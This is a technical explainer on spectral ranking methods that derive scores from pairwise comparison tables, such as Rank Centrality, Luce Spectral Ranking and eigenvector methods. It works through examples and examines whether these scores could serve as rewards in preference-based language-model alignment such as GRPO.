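# Spectral ranking from pairwise comparisons, and its possible use as a reward in preference-based alignment

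## What does a table of pairwise comparisons tell us about scores?

Spectral ranking methods turn comparisons between pairs of items into a numerical score for each item. They start with a table of how often each item beat each other item. They build a matrix from the table and compute one of its eigenvectors, a list of numbers that keep the same proportions when the list is multiplied by the matrix. These numbers are the scores. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) traces the idea back to work by Seeley in 1949. Its best-known descendant is PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to order web pages.

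Tables of pairwise comparisons are now used to train language models. Developers often have no formula for a good answer, so they ask people or other models which of two answers is better. Training requires a number for each answer, but a comparison only shows which of the two was preferred. Whether a spectral score would be a sensible choice depends first on what comparisons can determine, which statisticians have studied since the 1920s.

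### Items, tables and graphs

An item is anything that can be compared with another, such as a chess player, a wine, or a language model's response to a prompt. Raters could grade each item instead, but Negahban and colleagues remark that individuals' numerical ratings tend to be inconsistent. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert reports that almost everyone in that field trains on comparisons and treats ratings as secondary.

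Suppose judges compare items i and j a total of m_ij times. The win-fraction matrix M has as its entry M_ij the share of those comparisons that i won, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. It follows that M_ij + M_ji = 1, and the diagonal stays empty because no item meets itself. (Negahban and colleagues use the opposite convention, so anyone who goes to the original has to swap the indices.)

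In a toy example from *iREPO* (2024), nine annotators each compared every pair of three responses. Six preferred the first response to the second, six preferred the first to the third, and five preferred the second to the third, so M_12 = M_13 = 6/9 and M_23 = 5/9. Five wins out of nine is hardly evidence of anything, and 5,000 out of 9,000 would be strong evidence, but both give the same entry in M. A careful method therefore keeps the counts m_ij alongside M.

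The comparison graph has one node per item and an edge between each pair of items that judges compared. It is complete if judges compared every pair, as in a round-robin tournament, and incomplete otherwise. A complete graph on n items has n(n−1)/2 edges, which is 45 for ten items and 499,500 for a thousand, so large tables nearly always have gaps.

A rank order only lists the items from best to worst. Cardinal scores also measure how much better one item is than another, through the gaps or ratios between the scores. The win fractions are measured on pairs of items, so we have to assume a rule that relates them to a score for each item.

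### The Bradley-Terry-Luce model

The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. It gives each item i a positive strength w_i and sets

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j),

independently for each comparison. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount how Zermelo first wrote it down in the 1920s to rate chess players, how Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and how Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice. Dividing P(i beats j) by P(j beats i) leaves w_i / w_j, so the ratio of two strengths is the odds that the first item wins. This is what makes the strengths cardinal.

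Take four responses A, B, C and D to the same prompt, with strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1. The model then gives these probabilities that the row response beats the column response:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (8) | – | 2/3 | 0.8 | 8/9 |
| **B** (4) | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| **C** (2) | 0.2 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| **D** (1) | 1/9 | 0.2 | 1/3 | – |

With enough independent comparisons of every pair, the win-fraction matrix would settle on these values.

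The odds in the table multiply along a chain of comparisons. A has odds of 2 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 2 to 1 against C, so A has odds of 4 to 1 against C, which is the 0.8 in the first row. Hamilton and colleagues show, following an argument by Good from 1955, that if the odds multiply this way for every three items, the table must follow the BTL model. This is a strong restriction. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, count n(n−1)/2 free numbers in an arbitrary table of probabilities and n−1 in a BTL table, which for the four responses is six and three. Real judges can easily violate the restriction, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and the meaning of a fitted score is then much less clear.

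It is often convenient to work with the log-strength θ_i = log w_i. The model becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(θ_i − θ_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

and the function σ, the logistic function, squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. In the example the log-strengths are 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so each response sits 0.69 above the next.

### What comparisons cannot determine

Doubling all four strengths leaves every probability in the table unchanged, so comparisons determine strengths only up to a common factor, and log-strengths only up to a common additive constant. Getting definite numbers requires a convention. Negahban and colleagues make the strengths sum to one, which turns 8, 4, 2, 1 into 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets their geometric mean to one, which gives 2.83, 1.41, 0.71 and 0.35.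 Under this convention, a strength equals the odds of beating an average item, meaning one of strength 1. The choice of convention is harmless within one table, but comparing scores across two tables with no item in common can mislead, because a response that scores 0.53 in a group of poor answers may well be worse than one that scores 0.13 in a group of good ones.

The same freedom explains why the comparison graph must be connected, meaning that a path of edges leads from any item to any other. Suppose judges compare only A with B and C with D, and the data show that A is twice as strong as B and C is twice as strong as D. Strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for A, B, C and D fit the data exactly, but so do 8, 4, 200 and 100. Each separate piece of the graph has its own free factor, and more comparisons within the pieces will not remove it.

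If judges also compare B with C, that single extra edge joins the pairs A–B and C–D into the chain A–B–C–D, so all four items can be scored on one scale. If the odds are 2 to 1 at each link, A is favored over D by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, although nobody compared them directly. This inference is reliable only if the BTL assumption holds, and with few comparisons the sampling errors add up along the path.

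### Two simple ways to score

The simplest score is the win rate, also called the Borda score, which is the number of comparisons an item won, counting a tie as half a win, divided by the number it took part in. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, this is the average of the item's row in M. From the exact probabilities above, the win rates of A, B, C and D are 0.785, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.215. They put the items in the right order but don't preserve the ratios between their strengths. A has eight times the strength of D but less than four times its win rate.

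An item's win rate also depends on which opponents it met. On the chain A–B–C–D, with equally many comparisons on each edge, the expected win rates are 2/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3. B and C tie, even though B beats C two times out of three, because B also faces A, the strongest item, while C also faces D, the weakest.

The other standard score is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the set of strengths that makes the observed comparisons most probable under the BTL model. It maximises the log-likelihood

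ℓ(θ) = Σ m_ij [ M_ij log σ(θ_i − θ_j) + M_ji log σ(θ_j − θ_i) ],

where the sum runs once over each pair that judges compared. Setting the derivative with respect to θ_i to zero gives a condition with a plain reading:

Σ_j m_ij M_ij = Σ_j m_ij σ(θ_i − θ_j).

The left side is the number of comparisons that i won, and the right side is its expected number of wins given the fitted strengths and the opponents it met. The MLE makes the two sides equal for every item simultaneously. On the chain, the MLE recovers the ratio 8 : 4 : 2 : 1 from the exact probabilities because it accounts for B having faced a stronger opponent.

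These equations generally have no closed-form solution, so software solves them by iteration. Zermelo's original procedure starts from any positive strengths and repeatedly replaces each w_i by

(wins of i) / Σ_j [ m_ij / (w_i + w_j) ].

If all strengths start at 1 and the update changes them all at once, the denominator in the first pass is half the number of comparisons i took part in, so the result is twice the win rate. In the example, the first pass gives 1.57, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.43, and later passes spread these numbers out towards the true ratios. The win rate is therefore half of what the MLE procedure produces before it corrects for the strength of opponents. Newman rearranges the iteration so that it reaches the same answer, in some cases more than a hundred times faster. On the three responses in *iREPO*, Zermelo's version took 18 iterations and Newman's took 8.

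Han, Luo and Xu (2026) note in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that, with a fixed set of items, the MLE converges to the true strengths if the BTL model holds, the graph is connected and the number of comparisons on every edge keeps growing. On small tables, a finite MLE may not exist. If A wins every comparison, raising θ_A always makes the data more probable, so the estimate of θ_A goes to infinity. Ford proved in 1957 that a finite and unique MLE exists exactly when, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A connected graph does not guarantee this, because the condition depends on the outcomes of the comparisons. In the running example with a single comparison per pair, A wins all three of its comparisons with probability 2/3 × 0.8 × 8/9, or about 47%. With nine comparisons per pair, the probability that A wins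 all 27 falls to about one in 800. The usual fix is to add a penalty or a prior that pulls the log-strengths towards zero, which introduces some bias.

Spectral methods can also estimate the same strengths. Rank Centrality, the method of Negahban and colleagues, derives the scores from the long-run behaviour of a random walk over the comparison graph.

### How alignment training uses comparisons

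Preference-based alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to give responses people want. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use comparisons as a stand-in for human preferences because nobody can write those preferences down as a formula for training to optimise. The basic record contains a prompt, two responses and a mark for the better one. The mark comes from a person or from a judge, a model that reads both responses and picks one.

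In the classic procedure, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out in tutorial form, developers first fit a reward model. This is a network that reads a prompt x and a single response y and outputs a number r(x, y). Training minimises the logistic loss, the average over all records of

−log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ).

This is the BTL log-likelihood with the network's output in place of θ, apart from the sign and the averaging. A standard reward model therefore estimates log-strengths. If each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the data determine these log-strengths only up to a separate additive constant for each prompt.

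In preference-based alignment, the win-fraction matrix is almost empty. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that judges typically compare each response only once, which makes about N/2 comparisons for N responses. A maximum likelihood estimate from the table alone would have no common scale, because the pairs are unconnected, and no finite values, because one response wins each pair's only comparison. A reward network avoids both problems by learning from features that responses share, which also lets it score responses that no judge has seen. Public chatbot leaderboards, which rank whole models, have far more comparisons per item. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average.

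Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximize reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from a reference version of itself. Zeng and colleagues show that, at the exact optimum, the probability of a response with reward r is proportional to its probability under the reference version times exp(r/β). If the rewards are the log-strengths of the running example, the probability of A relative to D grows eightfold at β = 1 and 64-fold at β = 0.5. The new probabilities depend on the gaps between the rewards for a prompt, so adding a constant to all of those rewards has no effect.

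Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order. Correct order is enough when the system only picks the best of several samples, but it seems insufficient for the penalised objective, whose optimum changes whenever the gaps between scores change.

A newer procedure, group-relative training, works on several responses at a time. Its best-known form is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt the language model produces a group of G responses, each response receives a reward, and the algorithm standardises the rewards within the group:

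advantage of response i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the mean removes the constant that comparisons within a prompt cannot determine. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall scale of the rewards, so only their relative spacing remains.

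A reward model scores each response separately, so it doesn't produce a pairwise matrix for the group. A developer can instead have a judge compare pairs of responses within the group. The verdicts then form a G × G win-fraction matrix, whose graph is complete if the judge compares every pair. This takes 6 comparisons for a group of four and 120 for a group of sixteen. GRPO still requires one number per response, so some rule has to turn the matrix into G rewards. The win rate and the MLE are two such rules, and a spectral score could be used instead.

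## How does a random walk recover scores?

In Rank Centrality, the method of Negahban and colleagues, a random walk moves between items and tends to go to items that beat the current one. In the long run it spends more time on strong items than on weak ones, and the share of time it spends on an item is that item's score.

### Building the walk

Let d be the largest number of opponents that any item has. At each step from item i, the walk picks one of d slots at random. Each opponent of i fills one slot, and the remaining slots are empty. If the slot holds opponent j, the walk moves to j with probability M_ji, the share of their comparisons that j won. Otherwise it stays on i. The probability of moving from i to j is therefore

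P_ij = M_ji / d if judges compared i and j, and 0 if they did not.

The leftover probability is a self-loop, the chance of staying put:

P_ii = 1 − Σ_j P_ij, where the sum runs over all j other than i.

These numbers form the transition matrix P, and each of its rows sums to one.

Take the four responses A, B, C and D again, with strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1. Suppose that judges compared only three of the six pairs, A with B, A with D and C with D, but compared them so often that the win fractions have settled on the BTL probabilities. A and D have two opponents each, while B and C have one, so d = 2. B beats A one time in three, so the walk goes from A to B with probability 1/3 ÷ 2 = 1/6. A beats D eight times in nine, so the walk goes from D to A with probability 8/9 ÷ 2 = 4/9. The whole matrix is:

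| From \ to | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7/9 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/18 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| **D** | 4/9 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/9 |

Dividing by d is necessary because D loses to A with probability 8/9 and to C with probability 2/3, and these add up to 14/9, which exceeds 1. Yang and Ma (2026) point out in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* that every sufficiently large d gives the same scores. Raising d only makes the walk stay put more often.

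### From the walk to the scores

Suppose the walk is equally likely to start on any of the four responses. Multiplying these starting probabilities by P gives the probabilities after one step. For A, this is 1/4 × (7/9 + 1/3 + 4/9), or about 0.39. Repeating the multiplication is called power iteration, and it gives:

| Steps | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
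| 1 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The probabilities converge to 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, which are in the same 8 : 4 : 2 : 1 ratio as the true strengths. This limit is the stationary distribution π. Another step of the walk leaves it unchanged, so πP = π. Rank Centrality is a spectral method because π is therefore an eigenvector of P. The logarithms of π's entries equal the log-strengths up to an additive constant.

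### Why the strengths come out

The example is not a coincidence. With unlimited comparisons, M_ji equals w_j / (w_i + w_j) for every pair that judges compared. Multiplying the transition probability by w_i gives

w_i P_ij = w_i w_j / ( d (w_i + w_j) ) = w_j P_ji.

The middle expression stays the same if i and j trade places, so the two ends are equal. This property, called detailed balance, means that if the walk is on each item with probability proportional to the item's strength, it crosses every edge equally often in both directions. On the edge between A and D, for instance, 8 × 1/18 = 1 × 4/9.

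If the traffic balances on every edge, no item gains or loses probability overall. Summing over i, self-loops included, confirms this:

Σ_i w_i P_ij = Σ_i w_j P_ji = w_j Σ_i P_ji = w_j.

The last step holds because row j of P sums to one. The strengths, rescaled to sum to one, are therefore a stationary distribution.

Under the BTL model, every item has some chance of beating each of its opponents, so on a connected graph the walk can get from any item to any other. The walk therefore has only one stationary distribution. The item with the most opponents always has a self-loop, which stops the walk from alternating forever between two sets of items, so power iteration converges from any starting point.

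The proof holds whichever pairs the judges compared, as long as the graph is connected. It assumes the BTL formula and the same d in every row.

### Why beating a strong item counts for more

With a limited number of comparisons, the traffic on single edges no longer balances exactly, but the total flow into each item must still equal the total flow out. Writing this out for item i and solving for its score gives

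π_i = ( Σ_j π_j M_ij ) / ( Σ_j M_ji ),

where both sums run over the opponents of i. The numerator adds up i's win fractions, each weighted by the score of the opponent. A win over a high-scoring item therefore adds more than a win over a low-scoring one.

B has a higher score than C despite a lower win rate, because B's opponent is stronger. B's only opponent is A, whose score is 8. B wins a third of their comparisons, so its score is 8 × (1/3)/(2/3) = 4. C's only opponent is D, whose score is 1. C wins two thirds of their comparisons, so its score is 1 × (2/3)/(1/3) = 2.

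Negahban and colleagues saw the same effect in 362 one-day international cricket matches from 2012. England and Scotland both had a win ratio of 0.6, but Rank Centrality placed England third of 16 teams and Scotland twelfth, with a score about one-fiftieth of England's. Part of that gap may be noise, since Scotland had played only 15 matches. A version of the method that corrects for small samples placed England first and Scotland seventh, with England's score about one and a half times Scotland's.

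### What goes wrong with little data

If an item has won all its comparisons, every M_ji in its row is zero. The walk can reach the item but cannot leave it, so all the probability eventually collects there and every other item scores zero. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026), which uses Rank Centrality to rank homeless households and emergency patients from language models' pairwise judgments, describes this failure for tables with one comparison per pair. This failure is common in small tables. If judges compare each of the six pairs in the running example once, some response is unbeaten about 70% of the time.

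No move leads to an item that has never won, so its score is zero and its log-strength is minus infinity.

Yang and Ma show that the MLE and Rank Centrality both give unique, finite log-strengths if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other, which is equivalent to Ford's condition for the MLE. With one comparison per pair in the running example, this condition fails about 82% of the time, and switching from the MLE to Rank Centrality does not help when it does.

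Even when the condition holds, a few lucky results can distort the scores. Negahban and colleagues applied Rank Centrality to the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, treating each race as a set of pairwise comparisons between its 43 drivers. They first removed four drivers who had finished last in every race they entered, which left 83 drivers across the season. The method ranked P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second, although each had entered only one race and finished fourth. The walk spent 18% of its time on Jones, compared with 5% on Tony Stewart and 3% on Mark Martin, who had both driven in all 36 races.

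Jones scored high because only three drivers had ever beaten him, so the walk had three ways to leave him and dozens of ways to arrive. A single win also counted as a win fraction of 1, the same as a long unbroken series of wins. Jones's score was more than twice Pruett's although their records looked the same, so it evidently mattered a great deal which drivers happened to finish ahead of them.

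The remedy in the original paper is to add ε imaginary wins to each side of every pair. If n_ij is the number of times i beat j, the regularised transition probability is

P_ij = (1/d) × (n_ji + ε) / (n_ij + n_ji + 2ε).

In Bayesian terms, this starts each pair from a Beta(ε, ε) prior centred on even odds, which is flat when ε = 1 and bell-shaped when ε is larger, and updates it with the results. Negahban and colleagues suggest ε = 1 when nothing better is known. A single win then gives an estimated win rate of 2/3 instead of 1, while nine wins out of nine give 10/11, so the correction shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the formula is also applied to pairs that judges never compared, it treats each as an even match, which connects a disconnected graph.

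On the NASCAR data, setting ε = 3 moved Jones to 11th and Pruett to 12th and put Stewart and Martin in the top two places. Morgan Shepherd, who had done badly in all five of his races, dropped from 78th to last. Adding a penalty to the MLE moved the one-race drivers further, placing Jones 23rd and Pruett 24th.

Pokharel and colleagues used a different fix, borrowed from PageRank. With probability α = 0.01 at each step, the walk jumps to an item chosen at random, so no item can trap it. For a rank order, the choice between the two fixes may hardly matter. For cardinal scores it matters a lot. Suppose each pair in the running example meets once and the stronger response always wins. The scores are then:

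| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imaginary wins, ε = 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Random jumps, α = 0.01, d = 3 | 0.978 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

Both corrections recover the right order from the same six verdicts. But A's true score is 8 times D's, while the estimated ratio is 2.8 with imaginary wins and about 390 with random jumps. In a table this small, the gaps between scores depend largely on the correction and its setting.

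Imaginary wins treat all items alike. If some items are known to be similar, their results can be used to fill in missing comparisons instead. *Spectral Methods for Ranking with Scarce Data* (2020) proposes estimating how i would do against j from i's results against items similar to j. In the extreme case, items fall into clusters whose members perform about equally. The method could suit responses to a prompt, since many are near-copies of each other, but a poor measure of similarity would introduce errors into the scores.

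### Luce Spectral Ranking and the route to the MLE

*Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) shows that the MLE, like the Rank Centrality scores, is the stationary distribution of a random walk.

The derivation starts from the MLE's condition that actual and expected wins are equal, written here with win counts:

Σ_j n_ij = Σ_j (n_ij + n_ji) w_i / (w_i + w_j).

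Subtracting Σ_j n_ij w_i / (w_i + w_j) from both sides leaves

Σ_j w_j × n_ij / (w_i + w_j) = Σ_j w_i × n_ji / (w_i + w_j).

This equation equates the flow into item i, on the left, with the flow out, on the right, for a walk that moves from i to j at the rate n_ji / (w_i + w_j). The strengths that satisfy it for every item are the walk's stationary distribution and also the MLE. But the rates depend on the strengths we are trying to find.

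Luce Spectral Ranking (LSR) avoids this problem by treating all strengths as equal when setting the rates. The denominators are then equal and cancel, so the walk moves from i to j at a rate proportional to n_ji, the number of times j beat i. The original Rank Centrality uses the fraction M_ji instead. If judges compared every pair they saw the same number of times, the counts and fractions are proportional and both methods give identical scores.

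The original Rank Centrality and LSR can give very different scores when some pairs are compared far more often than others. Suppose A beat B in 66 of 99 comparisons, B beat C in 66 of 99, and C beat A in their only comparison. The 198 comparisons of A with B and B with C suggest strengths of 4 : 2 : 1, or 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The original Rank Centrality gives 0.18, 0.36 and 0.45, which ranks C first, because it gives the single upset as much weight as 99 comparisons. LSR gives 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. Yang and Ma include the counts in the method they call Rank Centrality, so anyone using software under that name should check which version it implements.

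The iterated form, I-LSR, drops the assumption that all items are equally strong. It runs LSR once, puts the resulting scores into the denominators w_i + w_j, computes the stationary distribution of the new walk, and repeats. A win between two items with low current scores now gets more weight than a win between two with high scores. The MLE is the procedure's only fixed point, and Maystre and Grossglauser prove that the procedure converges to it.

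The correction can be small, as it is for the three responses from *iREPO*. The first pass gives scores of 0.500, 0.267 and 0.233, the same as Rank Centrality because every pair has nine comparisons. The second pass gives 0.500, 0.269 and 0.231, which matches the MLE to three decimals.

The correction is bigger on large, sparse tables. Maystre and Grossglauser measured the gap between the one-pass scores and the MLE on GIFGIF, a dataset of 95,281 comparisons between 5,503 animated images. The root-mean-square gap in log-strength was 1.29 for LSR and 1.30 for Rank Centrality, or a factor of about 3.6 in strength. On 1.1 million comparisons of YouTube videos, the gaps were 0.42 and 0.43. Using counts instead of fractions therefore brought the scores only slightly closer to the MLE on these data, and most of the gap remained until the procedure was iterated.

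These figures measure distance from the MLE, not from the truth, which is unknown for such data. The two approaches seem to agree much better when there is plenty of data per item. Yang and Ma resampled human votes on 30 language models from the LMArena leaderboard and found that the MLE and count-weighted Rank Centrality performed similarly.

I-LSR also computes the MLE quickly. On the YouTube data it needed 12 passes and about 7 minutes, while Zermelo's iteration needed 8,680 passes and more than 6 hours. Each spectral pass takes longer, but it spreads information across the whole graph, whereas a pass of Zermelo's iteration updates each item using only its direct opponents. The advantage was much smaller on a set of chess games, where I-LSR took 44 seconds and Zermelo's iteration took 56.

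LSR can handle rankings of several items as well as pairs. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best item, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Each time an item is chosen from a set, LSR adds 1/(size of the set) to the rate from every other item in the set to the winner. Breaking a ranking into all its pairs, as in the NASCAR analysis above, wrongly treats the pairs as independent evidence. On the NASCAR results, the typical gap to the MLE was 0.19 for LSR and 0.75 for a spectral method that used the pairs.

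### Accelerated Spectral Ranking

The self-loops in Rank Centrality can make power iteration slow. Every row uses the same d, so if one item has far more opponents than the rest, the walk rarely leaves any of the others. Suppose judges compare one central item with each of 499 others and make no other comparisons, and all 500 items are equally strong. Then d = 499, and the walk leaves an outer item with probability (1/2)/499 = 1/998 at each step, so it stays there for about a thousand steps on average.

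Agarwal, Patil and Agarwal (2018), in *Accelerated Spectral Ranking*, divide each row by the item's own number of opponents, d_i, in place of d. From an outer item, the walk now moves with probability 1/2. The change breaks the detailed balance that made the strengths come out, but in a way that is easy to undo. The symmetric quantity is now

d_i w_i P_ij = w_i w_j / (w_i + w_j),

so the stationary distribution is proportional to d_i w_i, and dividing each entry by d_i recovers the strengths.

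In the three pairs of the running example, A and D each have two opponents, while B and C each have one. The new walk settles on the ratio 16 : 4 : 2 : 2 for A, B, C and D. Dividing each value by the item's number of opponents gives 8 : 4 : 2 : 1 again. Without this division, C and D would wrongly tie. In the long run, the remaining error shrinks by about 18% per step, compared with 10% for Rank Centrality.

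Agarwal and colleagues prove that the new walk gives the same final scores as Rank Centrality on any pairwise table with equal numbers of comparisons per pair, so the only gain is speed. In their simulations with 500 items, the new walk converged faster on random graphs and orders of magnitude faster on the star-shaped graph described above. Real data can be nearly as lopsided. In their YouTube data, the item with the most opponents had 600 times as many as the item with the fewest. If judges compare every pair in a group, however, all items have the same number of opponents and the new walk is identical to the original.

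## What other matrix methods give scores, and what do they assume?

Rank Centrality is one of many methods that use a matrix to turn comparisons into scores. The others build different matrices from the same table, and several fail to recover the true strengths even with unlimited data. We can test them on the responses A, B, C and D, with strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1, using win fractions that exactly equal the BTL probabilities. A method passes if it returns scores in the ratio 8 : 4 : 2 : 1, or the logarithms of these numbers. The test has an easier version with all six pairs and a harder one with only A–B, A–D and C–D, the three pairs from which Rank Centrality recovered the strengths.

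*Axioms for Centrality* (2013) describes two lines of eigenvector methods. Seeley studied which children in a group liked each other, rescaled each row of the table, and took the left eigenvector, which is the stationary distribution of a random walk. Rank Centrality belongs to this line. In 1952, Wei proposed ranking sports teams by the right eigenvector of the win table, without rescaling it, and Kendall popularised the idea. *Spectral Ranking* (Vigna, 2009) credits Landau with using a dominant eigenvector in 1915, before both Seeley and Wei.

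### Kendall and Wei: the wins of those one has beaten

Give every item one point. Then replace each item's points by the sum of its opponents' points, each multiplied by the item's win fraction against that opponent:

new r_i = Σ_j M_ij r_j.

The first pass gives each item its number of wins. In the second pass, a win is worth as many points as the beaten opponent has wins. Further passes converge, after rescaling, to an eigenvector of M, a vector r with Mr = λr, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. With all six pairs, and scores that sum to one, the passes give:

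| Passes | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.372 | 0.286 | 0.204 | 0.139 |
| Limit | 0.374 | 0.289 | 0.205 | 0.132 |
| True strengths | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.067 |

The order is right, but A's score is only 2.8 times D's, while A's strength is 8 times D's. Even the plain win rate is closer, with a ratio of 3.7.

To see what goes wrong, start the calculation from the true strengths. One pass gives

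Σ_j M_ij w_j = Σ_j w_i w_j / (w_i + w_j) = w_i Σ_j M_ji.

The result for each item is its strength w_i multiplied by its own losses, which are 0.64 for A and 2.36 for D. Rank Centrality divides each result by that item's losses, which recovers w_i. The Kendall–Wei method divides every result by the same λ, so strong items score too low and weak items too high.

Keener (1993), in *The Perron-Frobenius Theorem and the Ranking of Football Teams*, explains that the method has a usable answer if the matrix is irreducible, because the Perron-Frobenius theorem then guarantees a unique eigenvector with only positive entries. For a win table, irreducibility is the same as Ford's condition, which fails if even one team is winless. If each pair in the running example is compared once and the stronger response always wins, the points go from 3, 2, 1, 0 to 3, 1, 0, 0, then to 1, 0, 0, 0, and then to zero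 for all four responses.

College football teams usually meet at most once a season, so Keener replaced wins with shares of the points scored. If team i scored S_ij points against team j, then i receives (S_ij + 1) / (S_ij + S_ji + 2). A 3–0 victory counts as 0.8 of a win, and no entry is ever zero. Keener also divided each row by the number of games the team had played. Without that division, the three-pair test gives 2.83 : 1.44 : 1.02 : 1, which almost ties C with D because C has only one opponent. Dividing changes the result to 2.8 : 2.2 : 1.6 : 1, which is still far from the true ratios.

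The main complaint about the results concerned strength of schedule. A strong team with mostly weak opponents could not reach a high rank, and teams with losing records often appeared in the top 25. Keener doesn't treat this as a mathematical error, since some teams with losing records really are good. But the BTL calculation above suggests the linear formula credits teams for tough opponents in the wrong proportion.

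Katz proposed another way to deal with winless items in 1953, as *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) recounts. It adds up all the passes but shrinks the k-th by a factor α^k:

score = 1 + αM1 + α²M²1 + …,

where 1 stands for the list of starting points. The sum converges if α is below 1/λ. When the stronger response always wins, it converges for any α. Setting α = 1/2 gives about 3.4 : 2.25 : 1.5 : 1, and α = 1 gives exactly 8 : 4 : 2 : 1. That match is an accident. Each score is 1 + α times the next one down, so the ratios come from the user's choice of α and not from the verdicts.

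A less known method in Keener's paper passes both tests. Under the BTL model, M_ji w_i = M_ij w_j for every pair, which is the balance that Rank Centrality relies on. Keener looks for the vector that comes closest to satisfying all these equations at once, by minimising

Σ (M_ji r_i − M_ij r_j)², subject to Σ r_i² = 1,

with points scored in place of win fractions. The minimiser is an eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with Σ_j M_ji² on the diagonal and −M_ij M_ji elsewhere. With exact BTL fractions the sum falls to zero at the true strengths, and on a connected graph nowhere else. With noisy data the answer differs from Rank Centrality's, because Rank Centrality balances the total flow at each item instead of minimising the squared imbalance on each edge.

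### Saaty's ratio matrix and the geometric mean

Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process is a procedure for decisions such as choosing between suppliers. The decision-maker states how many times better one option is than another, usually on a scale from 1/9 to 9. The answers fill a ratio matrix with entries a_ij, where a_ji = 1/a_ij. Each option's weight is its entry in the right eigenvector of this matrix for the largest eigenvalue, λ_max.

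A win table can supply the ratios too. Negahban and colleagues use the odds a_ij = M_ij / M_ji, which equal w_i / w_j under the BTL model. In the running example, A's row is 1, 2, 4, 8. Multiplying it by the strengths gives 1×8 + 2×4 + 4×2 + 8×1 = 32, which is 4 times A's strength. Each of the other rows also gives 4 times its item's strength, so the method passes the six-pair test, with λ_max = 4.

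The ratios in this example are consistent, meaning that a_ik = a_ij × a_jk for any three items. Human answers rarely are. Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, give Saaty's inconsistency index as

CI = (λ_max − n) / (n − 1),

which is zero exactly when the matrix is consistent. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at odds of 2 to 1. Every row then sums to 3.5, so all three weights are equal, λ_max = 3.5 and CI = 0.25. Saaty divides CI by its average over random matrices of the same size and tolerates a result below 0.1.

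The main rival to the eigenvector is the geometric mean of each row,

w_i proportional to (a_i1 × a_i2 × … × a_in)^(1/n).

The geometric mean agrees with the eigenvector if the matrix is consistent or has only three items. Otherwise the two can disagree, and their defenders have argued about this for decades. One argument for the eigenvector is that power iteration multiplies ratios along chains of comparisons, so an item's weight depends on indirect evidence as well as on its own row. Bozóki and Csató call the eigenvector method the most popular weighting procedure, but most of the theoretical results they review favour the geometric mean.

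One objection to the eigenvector is that its ranking can change when the question is reversed to "how many times worse is i than j?", which should only invert every ratio. Bozóki and Csató give an example with five options and an inconsistency ratio of 0.082, which is within Saaty's limit. The usual eigenvector gives the first two options weights of 36.6 and 39.0 out of 100. The reversed question gives 40.6 and 36.4, so the winner changes. The geometric mean gives 38.7 and 37.3 for either question.

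An early simulation study concluded that only nearly tied options swap places. Bozóki and Csató give a counterexample, a matrix again within Saaty's limit, in which the weights of the top two options change from 38 and 33 to 33 and 38. A later study of 18 million simulated matrices found that the geometric mean usually lies between the two eigenvector results.

A second objection is that the eigenvector method can overturn a first choice that judges share. In another example, it puts option 1 first for each of two judges' tables, but puts option 2 first when the tables are merged entry by entry. The geometric mean cannot do this, because the logarithm of the merged score is the average of the logarithms of the judges' scores. The eigenvector method can also move an item's weight in the wrong direction when a single comparison changes. The geometric mean therefore looks like the safer choice,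 especially as it is easier to compute.

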